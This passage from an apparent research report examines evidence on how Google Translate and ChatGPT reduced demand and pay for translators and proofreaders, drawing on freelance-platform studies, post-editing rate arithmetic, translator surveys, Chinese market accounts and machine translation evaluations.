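Freelancers are the other obvious gap. Payroll counts omit them, and the Financial Times warns that its employment figures do too. Llanos-Paredes and Frey seem to have avoided this. According to the Coconote notes, they used the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to households, so it reaches the self-employed. Data USA, which reports household figures of this kind, gives 82,682 interpreters and translators in 2024, about 7,400 more than the Bureau of Labor Statistics does. But a household survey that asks about a person's main job still misses a teacher who translates at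 weekends.

All of these sources count interpreters and translators together. In May 2023, schools and general hospitals employed 29 per cent of the employees in the occupation, most of whom were probably interpreting for parents, pupils and patients. Google Translate could do little of that work in the 2010s. If translators made up half of the combined group (a hypothetical share) and the software harmed only them, their proportional loss would be twice the loss measured for the whole group.

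Fairman's last objection is that the missing American jobs may be in Brazil or Vietnam, since companies can now hire translators anywhere. A count of American workers can't rule this out. The effect on a translator in Ohio is the same, but a machine has not taken over work that moved to a cheaper translator abroad.

*AI-Driven Labor Substitution* (Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids several of these problems by looking at actual sales on a large freelance platform. It treats Google's switch to neural networks as a natural experiment. Google introduced the new system at different times for different languages, so the study could compare language pairs that already had it with pairs still waiting. A review, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), reports that the study found 13 to 20 per cent fewer transactions for routine "analytic" translations. The data came from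 one marketplace, but they record paid translation jobs and involve no interpreters or search data. The agreement between two studies with such different designs is the best reason to believe that Google Translate reduced demand for translators.

### The OECD's job adverts

An earlier study appears to contradict these findings. In *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz (2023) counted online job adverts for translators and interpreters from 2015 to 2019 in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. They stopped at 2019 so that the pandemic wouldn't distort the trend.

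Marques (2023) describes a mostly steady market in *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, a summary published by Lightcast, the company that supplied the job adverts. The number of adverts rose notably in the United States and Canada between 2018 and 2019, and rose over the whole period in every European country studied except Sweden. In Britain it fell sharply between 2016 and 2017 and then held level. *Bridging language barriers* (2023), a later OECD chapter in the same line of work, concludes that advances in machine translation did not replace language professionals in these years.

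This conclusion is stronger than the adverts can support, because there is no comparison group to suggest how demand would have grown if the software had not improved. The steady market is consistent with the American estimates, because the number of employed translators in the United States also grew through those years, though much more slowly than before. Fairman's point about agencies is a more serious problem here than for Llanos-Paredes and Frey, because a fall in freelance commissions would hardly show in adverts for staff.

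The study found that by 2019 more than 4.5 per cent of adverts in the English-speaking countries asked for editing or post-editing skills. The average advert there listed 12 skills, up from 8 in 2015, although some of the rise may only reflect longer adverts. The OECD chapter warns that a shift towards post-editing could lower translators' pay even if it doesn't affect their number.

### How much carries over to language models

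The Google Translate case shows that software can reduce demand for professionals without matching their work, as long as it is good enough for some of the clients who would otherwise have paid them.

The 0.7 figure relates searches for one product to jobs in one occupation, and there is no sensible way to convert it into an estimate for chatbots. It is even unclear whether their effect would be larger or smaller. Google Translate may already have taken the easiest work by 2022, leaving less for language models to take. Or the remaining work may have survived only because the older software wasn't good enough, so better models would threaten it more. The drop in self-employment since 2023 fits the second possibility better. But ChatGPT, like the Google Translate app, became available everywhere at once, and national totals can't separate its effect from that of a weak market for freelancers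 in general.

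## Freelance translators and proofreaders after ChatGPT

Researchers can study ChatGPT's effect by comparing kinds of work, since they can't compare places with and without it. Freelance platforms are the best place to do this. On a site such as Upwork, a client posts a job, freelancers bid for it, and the client picks one and pays through the site. Every job has a date, a price and a list of required skills, so economists can count translation or proofreading jobs before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and compare the change with that in jobs a chatbot couldn't do.

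Freelance work also responds sooner than staff work. A company that no longer needs a staff translator has to change or end a contract, and the translator probably does other things for it too. A client who no longer needs a freelancer just doesn't post the next job. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* gives roughly these reasons for starting with Upwork. A platform's data covers only the jobs arranged through it, so it misses an agency that emails the same translator every month. The next section covers some of that work through translators' own reports of lost income, and staff copyediting jobs come later.

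### Jobs per freelancer

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the public Upwork profiles of 79,322 freelancers, with job histories from January 2022 to April 2023. It compares content writers, editors and proofreaders, whom it counts as exposed to ChatGPT, with freelancers in less affected occupations, such as data entry and video editing. After ChatGPT's release, exposed freelancers started 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less than the comparison group's record would imply. The losses were still growing when the data ended.

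The 5.2 per cent loss is small in dollars, about $10 a month, because the average freelancer in the data earned around $200 a month on the platform. But Hui and colleagues collected the profiles in April 2023, so the data leave out anyone who had closed an account by then. If the people who lost the most work were also the most likely to leave, the true loss was larger.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, looked at translators separately, comparing them with freelancers in construction design, a field where ChatGPT was of little use, on another large, unnamed platform. They matched the two groups on experience, past jobs, pay and client ratings, which left 2,276 people, and followed them from May to October 2022 and from January to October 2023. Translators' jobs fell by 9.0 per cent and their earnings from translation by 29.7 per cent, relative to the designers. The fall in jobs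 seemed to deepen after March 2023. Evidently, Google's free software had not already taken over all the translation work that machines could do.

Web developers on the same platform gained, with 6.4 per cent more jobs and 66.5 per cent higher earnings than matched designers. Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which better AI cuts the time a freelancer needs for each job but also reduces the number of clients who need a freelancer. While the AI is weak, the first effect is larger and freelancers benefit. Past a level of quality they call the inflection point, the second effect is larger and every further improvement hurts freelancers. By this explanation, translation had passed its inflection point by 2023 and web development had not.

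The researchers tested the idea on eleven more kinds of work, treating the release of GPT-4 as a second improvement. Some markets gained after ChatGPT's release and lost after GPT-4's, but none did the reverse, as their model predicts. This is weak support, because only a few months separated the two releases. The gain for web developers is also in doubt, since studies of job postings found that demand for coding fell.

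### Jobs posted by clients

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu analysed 1,725,587 job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large international platform (Zhu, 2024, *How is AI affecting freelance jobs?*). Weekly postings for work that AI could automate fell by 21 per cent relative to postings for work with more manual steps, such as data entry and video editing. Postings for writing fell by 30 per cent and those for coding by 20 per cent.

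Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar figure with a different method in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*. They grouped 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023 by skill into 1,082 small markets, then scored each market by how closely its skills matched occupations that language models could affect. Postings in the exposed markets fell by 22.1 per cent relative to the others, and the total value of completed contracts fell by 31.5 per cent. The exposed group contained 917 of the markets, including many in programming, so the result covers text and code work in general and doesn't isolate translators or editors.

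*Winners and losers of generative AI*, by Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed of these studies. They sorted more than three million postings, from January 2021 to September 2023, into 116 clusters of similar skills. They then gave each cluster one of three labels with GPT-4o's help, overruling it where they disagreed. A cluster was substitutable if someone with no expertise could use a language model to do the work about as well as an expert. It was complementary if only an expert could do the work properly, but a model would at least halve the time. They labelled the rest unaffected. Only 12 clusters were substitutable, mostly writing and translation, and proofreading was one of the largest.

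Postings in the substitutable clusters fell by 24 per cent relative to the unaffected ones. Teutloff and colleagues also ran a placebo test, using only data from before ChatGPT's release and treating May 2022 as the release date. They found no effect, which suggests that postings in the two groups were not already diverging.

Demand in the cluster for translation between Western European languages fell by 23 per cent. It held up better for less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, which fits with models of the time working best in Western languages. Demand did not fall significantly in a separate cluster for Spanish localization and translation. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that this work needs a feel for nuance, but so does much of the translation between Western European languages.

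### Writing, proofreading and editing

Most of these results concern "writing", which is a poor stand-in for copyediting. Hui and colleagues put content writers, editors and proofreaders in one group, so their 2 per cent decline could come mainly from the writers. Brookings describes the same result as a decline for freelancers who offer copyediting and proofreading, which is true of the whole group but isn't a separate finding about those freelancers. Some of the lost writing work had nothing to do with publishing. Zhu describes freelancers in Kenya who wrote essays for American students and lost that trade within months of ChatGPT's release.

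Hui and colleagues had a reasonable argument for including editors. Anyone can paste a text into ChatGPT, ask for a copyedit and see the result immediately. But a client without some of a proofreader's skill will notice the changes and not the errors ChatGPT missed or the corrections that altered the meaning. This makes it easy to stop hiring a proofreader, whether or not ChatGPT is as good.

Only Teutloff and colleagues have separate results for proofreading. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*, lists proofreading among the declining clusters but doesn't give the size of the fall. The cluster for editing did not fall significantly. Clients may have given the last check for errors to a machine and kept paying people for the harder work on style and sense, but the labels come from clients, who may use "editing"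 for anything from correcting commas to restructuring a book. Teutloff and colleagues also warn that estimates for single clusters are noisy, and advise readers to rely only on the largest rises and falls. Publishers with their own lists of copyeditors have no reason to post on a platform, so the results are mostly evidence about small clients.

### From 2 per cent to 24 per cent

| Study | Data end | What they counted | Comparison group | Change |
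|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | April 2023 | Jobs per freelancer, writing and editing | Less affected occupations | −2% (earnings −5.2%) |
| Qiao and colleagues | October 2023 | Jobs per freelancer, translation | Construction designers | −9.0% (earnings −29.7%) |
| Zhu | July 2023 | Postings, automatable work | More manual work | −21% (writing −30%) |
| Liu and colleagues | August 2023 | Postings, exposed markets | Less exposed markets | −22.1% |
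| Teutloff and colleagues | September 2023 | Postings, substitutable skills | Unaffected skills | −24% (Western European translation −23%) |

The two smallest figures measure jobs per freelancer, and the others measure postings. If postings fall by a fifth and a fifth of the freelancers close their accounts, the average number of jobs per remaining freelancer would stay the same and show no loss.

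The way economists handle empty months also makes the figures per freelancer look small. Most freelancers on these sites have no job in a given month, and zero has no logarithm, so researchers who work with logarithms usually add one to every count first. Qiao and colleagues kept the empty months in their data, so they must have made some adjustment of this kind. If they added one, their 9 per cent is a fall in "one plus the number of jobs". The translators they collected averaged about 0.43 jobs a month, so the fall in actual jobs would be roughly

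0.09 × (1 + 0.43) ≈ 0.13 jobs a month, or 30 per cent of 0.43.

The same calculation for Hui and colleagues, whose freelancers started a job every two to three months, raises the fall from 2 per cent to about 7 per cent. Their own breakdown gives a similar figure: exposed freelancers were 1.2 per cent less likely to get any work in a month, and those who got some had 4.7 per cent fewer jobs, a combined fall of nearly 6 per cent. On this reading the Upwork result is still the smallest of the five, but no longer ten times smaller than the others.

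Percentages for earnings are even more sensitive to adding one before taking logarithms, because the result then depends on whether earnings are measured in dollars or cents. The 29.7 per cent for translators and the 66.5 per cent for web developers are therefore better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

Postings for unaffected skills grew by 17 per cent after ChatGPT's release, so part of the 24 per cent relative fall in substitutable postings comes from growth in the comparison group. Teutloff and colleagues subtract 17 from 24 and report that substitutable postings fell by 7 per cent in absolute terms. The two changes should be multiplied instead, and 1.17 × 0.76 is about 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Liu and colleagues made a similar but smaller error by reading a change in logarithms directly as a percentage. Their 22.1 per cent fall should be 19.8 per cent.

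Finally, the Upwork data stop five months after ChatGPT's release, while the other datasets run for eight to eleven months. The effect grew over time where researchers could track it, so a shorter study should find a smaller one. The agreement among the three larger estimates is also limited evidence, because the researchers don't name their platforms and some may have used the same one.

### Experience and length of job

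Two universities' descriptions of the Teutloff study in January 2025 appeared to contradict each other. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Winners and Losers of Generative AI in the Freelance Job Market* (2025) reported that in work that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, demand fell most for experienced workers. The University of Copenhagen's release reported a particularly strong decline in jobs aimed at freelancers with limited experience.

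The paper supports neither claim as applied to translators and proofreaders. Clients can ask for a novice, an intermediate or a veteran when they post a job. In substitutable work, postings fell by about 17 per cent for novices, 24 per cent for intermediates and 26 per cent for veterans. Oxford has the order right, but the gap between novices and veterans is smaller than its margin of error, and Teutloff and colleagues describe the effect as roughly similar at every level. In complementary work such as programming, only postings for novices fell significantly, by about 15 per cent. Copenhagen seems to have applied that result to the whole market. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review that shares two authors with the study, also limits the novice result to complementary work.

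These figures measure what clients asked for, not who lost work, since a novice can bid for a veteran's job. Hui and colleagues followed individual Upwork freelancers and found that, within the same occupation, those with better reviews and longer records lost more work. They think ChatGPT let weaker freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients saw less reason to pay extra. Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators were more likely than newer ones to leave the market.

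Leaving translation may have been the better choice for some translators. Liu and colleagues found that freelancers moved towards programming after ChatGPT made it easier to learn, especially those with higher earnings per bid and better ratings. Programming jobs on that platform paid $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Yiu, Seamans and Raj followed 312,143 freelancers and found that people in shrinking fields such as copywriting and translation were much more likely than others to switch to a new category of work. Qiao and colleagues counted only translation income, so their data would show a loss of income even for a translator who switched successfully.

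Job length made a clearer difference than experience. Substitutable postings for work of up to three weeks fell by about 25 per cent. The estimated falls for longer jobs were between 6 and 13 per cent, and none was statistically significant. About half of the postings in this group were short, so short jobs account for most of the loss. Zhu reports that pay rose very slightly for automatable jobs, and suspects that clients stopped posting simple jobs but kept posting complicated ones. Teutloff and colleagues found no such rise in clients' budgets, and estimated a fall of 12 per cent, just short of statistical significance.

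Freelancers who stayed faced more competition. Applications per posting in substitutable work rose by about 22 per cent, almost entirely because there were fewer postings. A translator with the same rate and reputation as before could therefore win fewer jobs.

### 2025 and 2026

The five estimates above all end in 2023, when ChatGPT was far weaker than today's models. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork staff, has the most recent figures. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, postings for content writing on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Over the following year, their share of all postings fell from about 1.8 per cent to 1.3 per cent. These figures start after ChatGPT's release, so the losses come on top of the initial fall.

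The decline in writing work continued for more than three years, and there is no sign of clients coming back. However, the figures have no comparison group, and both companies would benefit if readers concluded that AI was reorganizing freelance work more than destroying it. Chin and colleagues stress that simple substitution doesn't explain everything. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 followed the expected pattern, losing share on Upwork if people often used ChatGPT for them and gaining share if people rarely did, while the other 20 did not.

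Web development lost about two percentage points of share between early 2025 and early 2026, more than any other category. Qiao and colleagues' model predicts such a downturn once AI becomes good enough at the work. But mobile development gained slightly more than web development lost, so some clients may have wanted apps instead of websites.

Translation and proofreading are not among the 15 categories whose share of postings fell most, where the smallest drop was 0.09 percentage points. This is only mildly reassuring because both are small parts of the platform. A category with 0.2 per cent of postings could lose a third of them without making the list. No study here measures translation or proofreading separately after 2023.

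Some freelancers still worried about AI replacing their work in the summer of 2025. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews from that summer with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, nine of them in marketing and writing. Of the 96 answers that discussed AI, 31 mentioned it replacing work. Most of the freelancers also used AI. They were recruited through personal contacts and Facebook groups, so the interviews can't show how common either experience was.

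Chin and colleagues cite earlier Upwork research that found growing demand for complex services, including supervising, reviewing and correcting AI output. They count requests to improve machine-made work as "AI-related" postings, along with chatbot building and video production. After they adjusted for the kind of work and the month, fixed budgets for AI-related postings were 52 per cent higher than for other jobs, but hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher. The larger budgets mostly reflected bigger projects.

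## From translating to correcting machine drafts

A posting on a freelance platform counts as one job whether the client wants a translation or only corrections to a machine's draft, so the number of postings can stay steady while translators' pay falls. How much they lose depends on how agencies set their prices and how much time the draft saves.

### One manual, before and after

Suppose a manufacturer asks an agency to translate a 10,000-word manual from English into French. The agency charges 10 cents a word, or €1,000 in total. (It would normally charge less for sentences already in its translation memory, but suppose there are none.) A freelance translator drafts the translation and checks her own work for €500. A second translator revises it against the English for €200. The agency keeps €300 for its project manager, other costs and profit. The prices are invented, but the order of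 the work follows the ISO standard described in the opening section.

Now suppose the agency uses a machine draft. Most agencies probably would, since almost all the firms that the British association of translation companies interviewed early in 2026 used AI in some way (ATC 2026). The agency runs the manual through a translation engine for almost nothing and sends one freelancer the English and the draft side by side. She compares them sentence by sentence and corrects the errors, which is roughly what the reviser used to do.

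The client expects a discount. In Understanding AI's 2023 article *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, Arle Lommel of the market research firm CSA estimated that post-edited translation typically cost about 60 per cent as much as traditional translation. At that rate, the manufacturer would pay €600. If the agency still keeps €300, the freelancer gets the other €300, or 3 cents a word instead of 5, leaving nothing for a reviser. A careful agency could still hire one, but it would have to pay for the work out of its own share or the freelancer's.

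Some clients produce the draft themselves. Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators* describes publishers and universities that put whole documents through DeepL, a translation service, and ask translators to check the result for a fraction of the normal price. The corrections often help to train the software.

According to a survey by the agency GTS Translation, around half of translators charge their full rate for post-editing. Most of the others take off between 10 and 30 per cent, and a few take off as much as 50. These rates are self-reported, and translators who insist on the full rate may get less post-editing work.

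The international standard for post-editing, ISO 18587, partly supports the translators' position, because it defines full post-editing as producing a result comparable to a human translation. A reader replying to the Understanding AI article argued that equal quality deserves equal pay, and that nobody expects a hairdresser to charge less because the customer brought the scissors. But if correcting a draft really takes half as long, some translators will compete by charging less, since they can still earn as much per hour as before.

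### When post-editing pays less per hour

A translator's hourly pay is her rate per word multiplied by the number of words she gets through in an hour. Post-editing therefore pays less than translating whenever

words per hour post-editing ÷ words per hour translating < translating rate ÷ post-editing rate.

She earns less per hour if the percentage cut in her rate is larger than the percentage of time she saves. At Lommel's 60 per cent, she has to save at least 40 per cent of her time.

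Suppose the translator in the example drafts and checks 500 words an hour. Translating the manual then takes her 20 hours and pays €25 an hour. To earn the same hourly rate from post-editing at €300, she has to finish in 12 hours. Even if the draft is perfect, she has to compare it with the original, which takes 10 hours at 1,000 words an hour. That leaves two hours for corrections, enough for 120 at a minute each, or about one for every 83 words. If the draft needs 300 corrections, the job takes 15 hours, five fewer than translating the manual herself, but pays only €20 an hour.

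The table repeats the sum for the discounts in the two sources, with the same invented speeds.

| Cut in the rate | Where the figure comes from | Longest the job can take at €25 an hour | Corrections she can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | GTS Translation, low end of the usual range | 18 hours | 480 |
| 30% | GTS Translation, high end of the usual range | 14 hours | 240 |
| 40% | Understanding AI, discount to the client | 12 hours | 120 |
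| 50% | GTS Translation, largest discount | 10 hours | 0 |

If a translator is paid half her normal rate to correct a machine draft, even a flawless draft only lets her break even. A better translation engine helps her while the rate stays the same, but it also gives the agency a reason to lower the rate. She accepts the price before she knows how bad the draft is, so she loses money if it is poor, even though the agency chose the engine.

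Some rates have fallen much further. *年轻译员的窄路* ("The narrow road of young translators", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), profiles four translators, including Pan Ting, who translates patents. When she started in 2019, beginners typically earned 80 to 120 yuan per thousand characters. She now sees low-end jobs offered everywhere at 30 to 40 yuan. Between the midpoints, that is a cut of 65 per cent, so a translator would have to work nearly three times as fast to earn the same. Pan Ting says that correcting a machine's draft takes as much effort as translating from scratch. If so, hourly pay has also fallen by 65 per cent. This is close to the worst case, because the 30 to 40 yuan is for low-end work in general, some of which may not be post-editing.

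Since 2024 the Chinese agencies Pan Ting works with have also lowered their rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time and stopped paying for repeated text. Patents contain a lot of repetition. If a fifth of a 30,000-character patent is repeated text, a translator paid 80 yuan per thousand characters gets 1,920 yuan instead of 2,400, though she still has to read the repeated passages to make sure they fit.

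In 2023 Lommel thought faster work might eventually raise translators' incomes. Several translators interviewed for the same article said drafts were often so bad that fixing them took longer than starting again. Engines have improved a lot since then (the next section covers tests of their errors), so that complaint probably applies to fewer texts now, but the complaint about rates doesn't depend on bad drafts.

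### What translators report

Before ChatGPT, many translators could still turn down post-editing. In a 2022 survey by the French translators' society, 57 per cent said they refused it because it was dull or paid too little, and those who accepted it got about a fifth of their business from it. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites these figures alongside a British survey from the summer of 2024, in which members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) reported that post-editing made up 23.5 per cent of their work on average. That average is misleading, because the share was below 25 per cent for almost two-thirds of them and above half for nearly a fifth.

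Only a quarter of the British translators felt fairly paid for their experience, according to ITI (2026). Those who did more post-editing were less likely to feel fairly paid. Low post-editing rates may explain this, but translators already unhappy with their pay may also accept post-editing because they are short of well-paid work.

The best-known figures on lost work are also from 2024. According to AI Sidequest's *Scoop*, the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, found that 36 per cent of the translators it surveyed had lost work because of AI and 43 per cent had seen their income lose value. More than three-quarters of the translators and illustrators expected AI to reduce their future income. These answers are out of date, since models were far weaker then than they are today.

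Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed translators through Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025. Most respondents translated from English into French, two languages that machines handle well. Many reported losing work, and many had clients who insisted on AI tools. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was moving from translation to post-editing. Asked whether AI had made them think of leaving the profession, 29.4 per cent said yes, 52.8 per cent said no and the rest were undecided. Asked how they felt about AI in translation, 44 per cent had mixed feelings, and of the rest, slightly more were positive than negative.

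The Quebec results are hard to compare with those from Britain, where 66 per cent of ITI members expected to stay in the profession for at least five years. Quebec looks more pessimistic, but the British question covered every reason for leaving, including retirement, while the Quebec question covered only AI. A 63-year-old translator planning to retire might give the pessimistic answer in Britain and the optimistic one in Quebec. The surveys were also more than a year apart, and machine translation changes quickly.

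The newest large survey is the 2026 European Language Industry Survey (ELIS). It concluded that translators and agencies are gradually moving from producing translations to offering a wider range of language services, amid "widespread concerns", as quoted in *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026*, a presentation by Aboelezz, Hebblethwaite and Worne (2026) to the Chartered Institute of Linguists' conference. Freelancers who answered the survey said they were adapting and resilient. ELIS panellists discussed ways to cope, including learning to use AI, finding clients directly, specialising, and adding work such as editing and marketing. Bowker and Rodrigues add that European translators again reported a drop in work, but that business grew in entertainment, arts and culture.

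### Who answers the surveys

Bowker and Rodrigues invited about 2,750 people. Of these, 499 started the questionnaire and 175 (about 6 per cent) finished it. The 29.4 per cent who were thinking of leaving are 58 of the 197 people who answered that question. If nobody else was thinking of leaving, the share across the whole association would be only 2 per cent. This is very unlikely, but the survey can't rule it out.

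Over half of the respondents were freelancers, who have more to fear from AI than staff translators and so may have been keener to answer. A similar bias can arise when a professional body asks its members for their experiences. Hebblethwaite's *Changes in work volumes* describes a newsletter in which the Chartered Institute of Linguists asked freelancers how their workload had changed in 2024. Members whose workload hadn't changed had little reason to write in.

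The opposite bias is just as serious. Nearly half of the Quebec respondents had worked as translators for 21 years or more, and only 2.2 per cent for two years or less. The survey probably missed translators who left in 2024 and let their membership lapse, as well as people who never found a first client and so never became members.

Agencies drop out of ELIS too. The survey relies on volunteers, and the European Commission's *Final week to contribute to the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026* (2025) invited any language professional, company, student or trainer to take part. *Where Did the LSCs Go?* (2025), published by ELIA, a European association of language companies, reports that the number of agencies that answered fell from 257 to 179 in the 2025 edition, a drop of 30 per cent in a year. Some may have been too busy to reply, but agencies that close can't reply at all, so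 an annual survey gradually loses its worst cases. This may also explain some of the resilience that freelancers reported in 2026.

### China

Post-editing is already the most common way to deliver a translation job in China. Translation companies there deliver about 40 per cent of their jobs as machine drafts with human post-editing and nearly 30 per cent by technology alone, which leaves roughly 30 per cent for everything else. Among professional translators, 99.1 per cent now work with a machine in some way. Peng Tianyang, who heads the translation school at Beijing International Studies University, gave these figures in a talk in Beijing in June 2026, drawing on the *2026 China Translation Industry Development Report*, an industry publication. The newspaper report *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?") covers the talk (樊, 2026).

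The same publication counts about 6.867 million people working in translation, 0.9 per cent more than a year earlier. The industry's output fell in 2025, so more people shared less revenue, which fits Pan Ting's account of falling rates. Peng warned against too much pessimism, because the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. Their revenue shows that clients still want translation, but most of that money won't go to translators.

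A headcount, like the American unemployment figures, can hide a loss of work. Pan Ting now translates as a sideline and takes less work when the market is bad, but a count that covers part-timers would still include her.

The 30 per cent of jobs that are fully automatic cannot all count as displacement either, because some of those texts would have gone untranslated if a person had to do them. Lommel made this point about the cheap end of the market, where the usual alternative to machine translation is no translation. If the total number of jobs had stayed the same, people would have lost 30 per cent of them. If it had grown by 43 per cent, the 70 per cent that still involve people would equal the entire old market. Without a figure for the growth in jobs, we cannot tell where between these cases China falls.

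Huxiu's account of Anna, who founded a translation company in 2017, shows how much else changed besides AI. Her company's annual income fell from 700,000 or 800,000 yuan to between 300,000 and 400,000 when the pandemic stopped international meetings. Since 2023, while AI translation was spreading, it has been steady at 600,000 to 700,000. Anna now concentrates on medical work and has almost given up low-end written translation. She charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting. Written translation has declined much more than interpreting. Her best written jobs used to pay 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters, and most clients now offer 150 to 200 or less. Anna blames both AI and an oversupply of English graduates, and foreign companies have also cut back their business in China. Pan Ting suspects that clients sometimes cite AI mainly to get a lower price.

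### The work beginners learned on

In the invented example of the manual, the machine took over the drafting, which a fairly new translator could do. Someone still had to compare the draft with the original, and agencies would rather give that work to someone experienced. Beginners can learn something by correcting drafts, but they have to spot mistakes they haven't yet learned to avoid.

The Chinese translators say that small, badly paid jobs used to give newcomers something to put on a CV. Clients with important work now choose people with five or ten years' experience, and the cheap jobs that remain pay or teach too little to build a career on. Newcomers therefore can't get the experience they need to be hired. Tianyi, who qualified as an interpreter while still an undergraduate and trained for a career in simultaneous interpreting, now has a job in another field and takes occasional interpreting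 assignments when the time and the fee suit her. Four people are too few to show how common this is, and two of them entered the trade when it was booming, which makes the present look worse by comparison.

Bowker and Rodrigues point out that trainee translators in Quebec used to practise on general, straightforward texts, which clients increasingly give to AI. Graduates there are eligible for the title of certified translator only if their degree includes a work placement, so students need someone willing to supervise them. Of the 48 respondents in a position to supervise, 13 said AI had made them unwilling, 10 said it had made them less willing, 18 said it made no difference and seven were more willing. These numbers are small, but if they are typical, a shortage of supervisors could limit the number of new certified translators even if there was enough work for them.

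Bowker and Rodrigues suggest that translators could use government schemes such as Young Canada Works, which may cover up to half the cost of employing a young person, or up to 70 per cent at a non-profit organisation. They also suggest that universities run simulated translation agencies, where students manage projects, revise and post-edit. The simulations would give students practice, but they wouldn't solve the Chinese newcomers' problem, because clients want to see paid work.

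Fewer students may want to join the profession in any case. Manning (2026) writes in *Translation in the Age of AI* that when she tells people she is studying for a master's degree in translation, they tend to reply that AI is about to take her job. She argues that there is hope for new translators, but surveys of the profession miss anyone who believes the warnings and doesn't apply.

### Employers that are cutting and hiring

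Bowker and Rodrigues report that the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the main employer of translators in Canada, has announced plans to reduce its workforce by 25 per cent by 2030. They mention this in a discussion of AI but don't give the Bureau's reasons. AI is an obvious possible reason, since departments that can produce their own drafts will send the Bureau less text. But a government employer's size also depends on budgets, and an ageing workforce makes it easier to shrink. If 5 per cent of the staff retired or resigned each year and the Bureau replaced none of them, it would be 23 per cent smaller after five years without dismissing anyone. In that case new graduates would be the most affected.

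The other much-discussed case is the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, in California, one of the world's most prestigious translation schools. In 2025 it announced that it would end its in-person graduate programmes in summer 2027. Many observers saw AI as the main cause, 樊 reports, but the closure is weak evidence about how much work translators have. The institute is also ending courses in subjects such as nuclear non-proliferation, which translation software can hardly explain. It probably has wider problems with money or enrolment. Anxiety about AI may have made these worse by putting off applicants in translation, but so may high American tuition fees and the difficulty of getting a student visa.

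Meanwhile, the European Union's institutions are looking for more English translators. The Irish Times' *‘The focus is finding people from Ireland’* (2026) describes a recruitment drive that included a European Parliament careers event in Dublin in October. EU staff posts normally require citizenship of a member state, so since Brexit most native English speakers who qualify have been Irish. The newspaper expects recruitment to be difficult because Ireland has the lowest proportion of secondary school students learning two or more foreign languages. Since the EU is recruiting from a small pool, its difficulty filling posts is weak evidence about demand for translators elsewhere.

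## Machine translation tested against professional translators

Clients and agencies cut translators' rates because they assume machine drafts are nearly right. This assumption is hard to test because most sentences have several correct translations, and competent readers disagree about which is best.

### How researchers judge a translation

Older automatic scores, such as BLEU and ChrF, count how many words or characters a translation shares with a reference translation, usually written by a person. They take little computation, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number. But if the reference is "She postponed the meeting" and the machine translation is "She put the meeting off", the score falls even though both are correct. Newer scores, such as COMET and MetricX, come from neural networks trained to predict the ratings people would give. Some need only the original and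 the translation, without a reference. Researchers also use language models to rate translations.

In direct assessment, human raters give each translation a score from 0 to 100. *Remedy* (2025), a paper on automatic scoring, contrasts this with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error and label its severity and type, such as mistranslation or omission. Error span annotation is a compromise in which raters highlight each error, mark it as minor or major, and then score the whole passage out of 100.

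A plain count of errors can mislead because it ignores severity. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) assigns 1 penalty point to a minor error, 5 to a major one and 10 to a critical one. A translation with four misplaced commas gets 4 points, while one that drops the "not" from a dosage instruction could get 10.

Results also depend on who rates the translations. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared several ways of rating the same English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from a 2020 competition. Professional translators who marked errors ranked the human translations well above the machine ones. Their ratings agreed poorly with the competition's own, which came from crowdworkers for Chinese and from a mix of researchers and translators for German. The choice of raters had also been a problem for a 2018 claim that machines had matched people at translating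 Chinese news.

Careful raters also disagree with each other. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) asked ten annotators with degrees or training in English to score 651 translations between English and Chinese from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a given translation typically differed from their average by about 16 points. Detecting a gap of two or three points between a machine and a human translator therefore takes thousands of ratings.

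### The 2025 competition

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the best-known annual machine translation contest. Teams translate texts they haven't seen before, the organisers add output from language models and online translation services, and people rate the results. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the 2025 contest compared 60 systems. In nine of 15 language pairs, raters scored at least one machine clearly above the human translation. In the other six, the human translation was in the top group, whose ratings are too close to separate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 pairs.

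This is weaker evidence against translators than it looks. Each reference is a single commissioned translation, and a better or less hurried translator might have improved on it. The raters were professional annotators, but the organisers deliberately chose texts that needed no specialist knowledge, so the contest left out the contracts and patents that clients pay specialist translators to handle.

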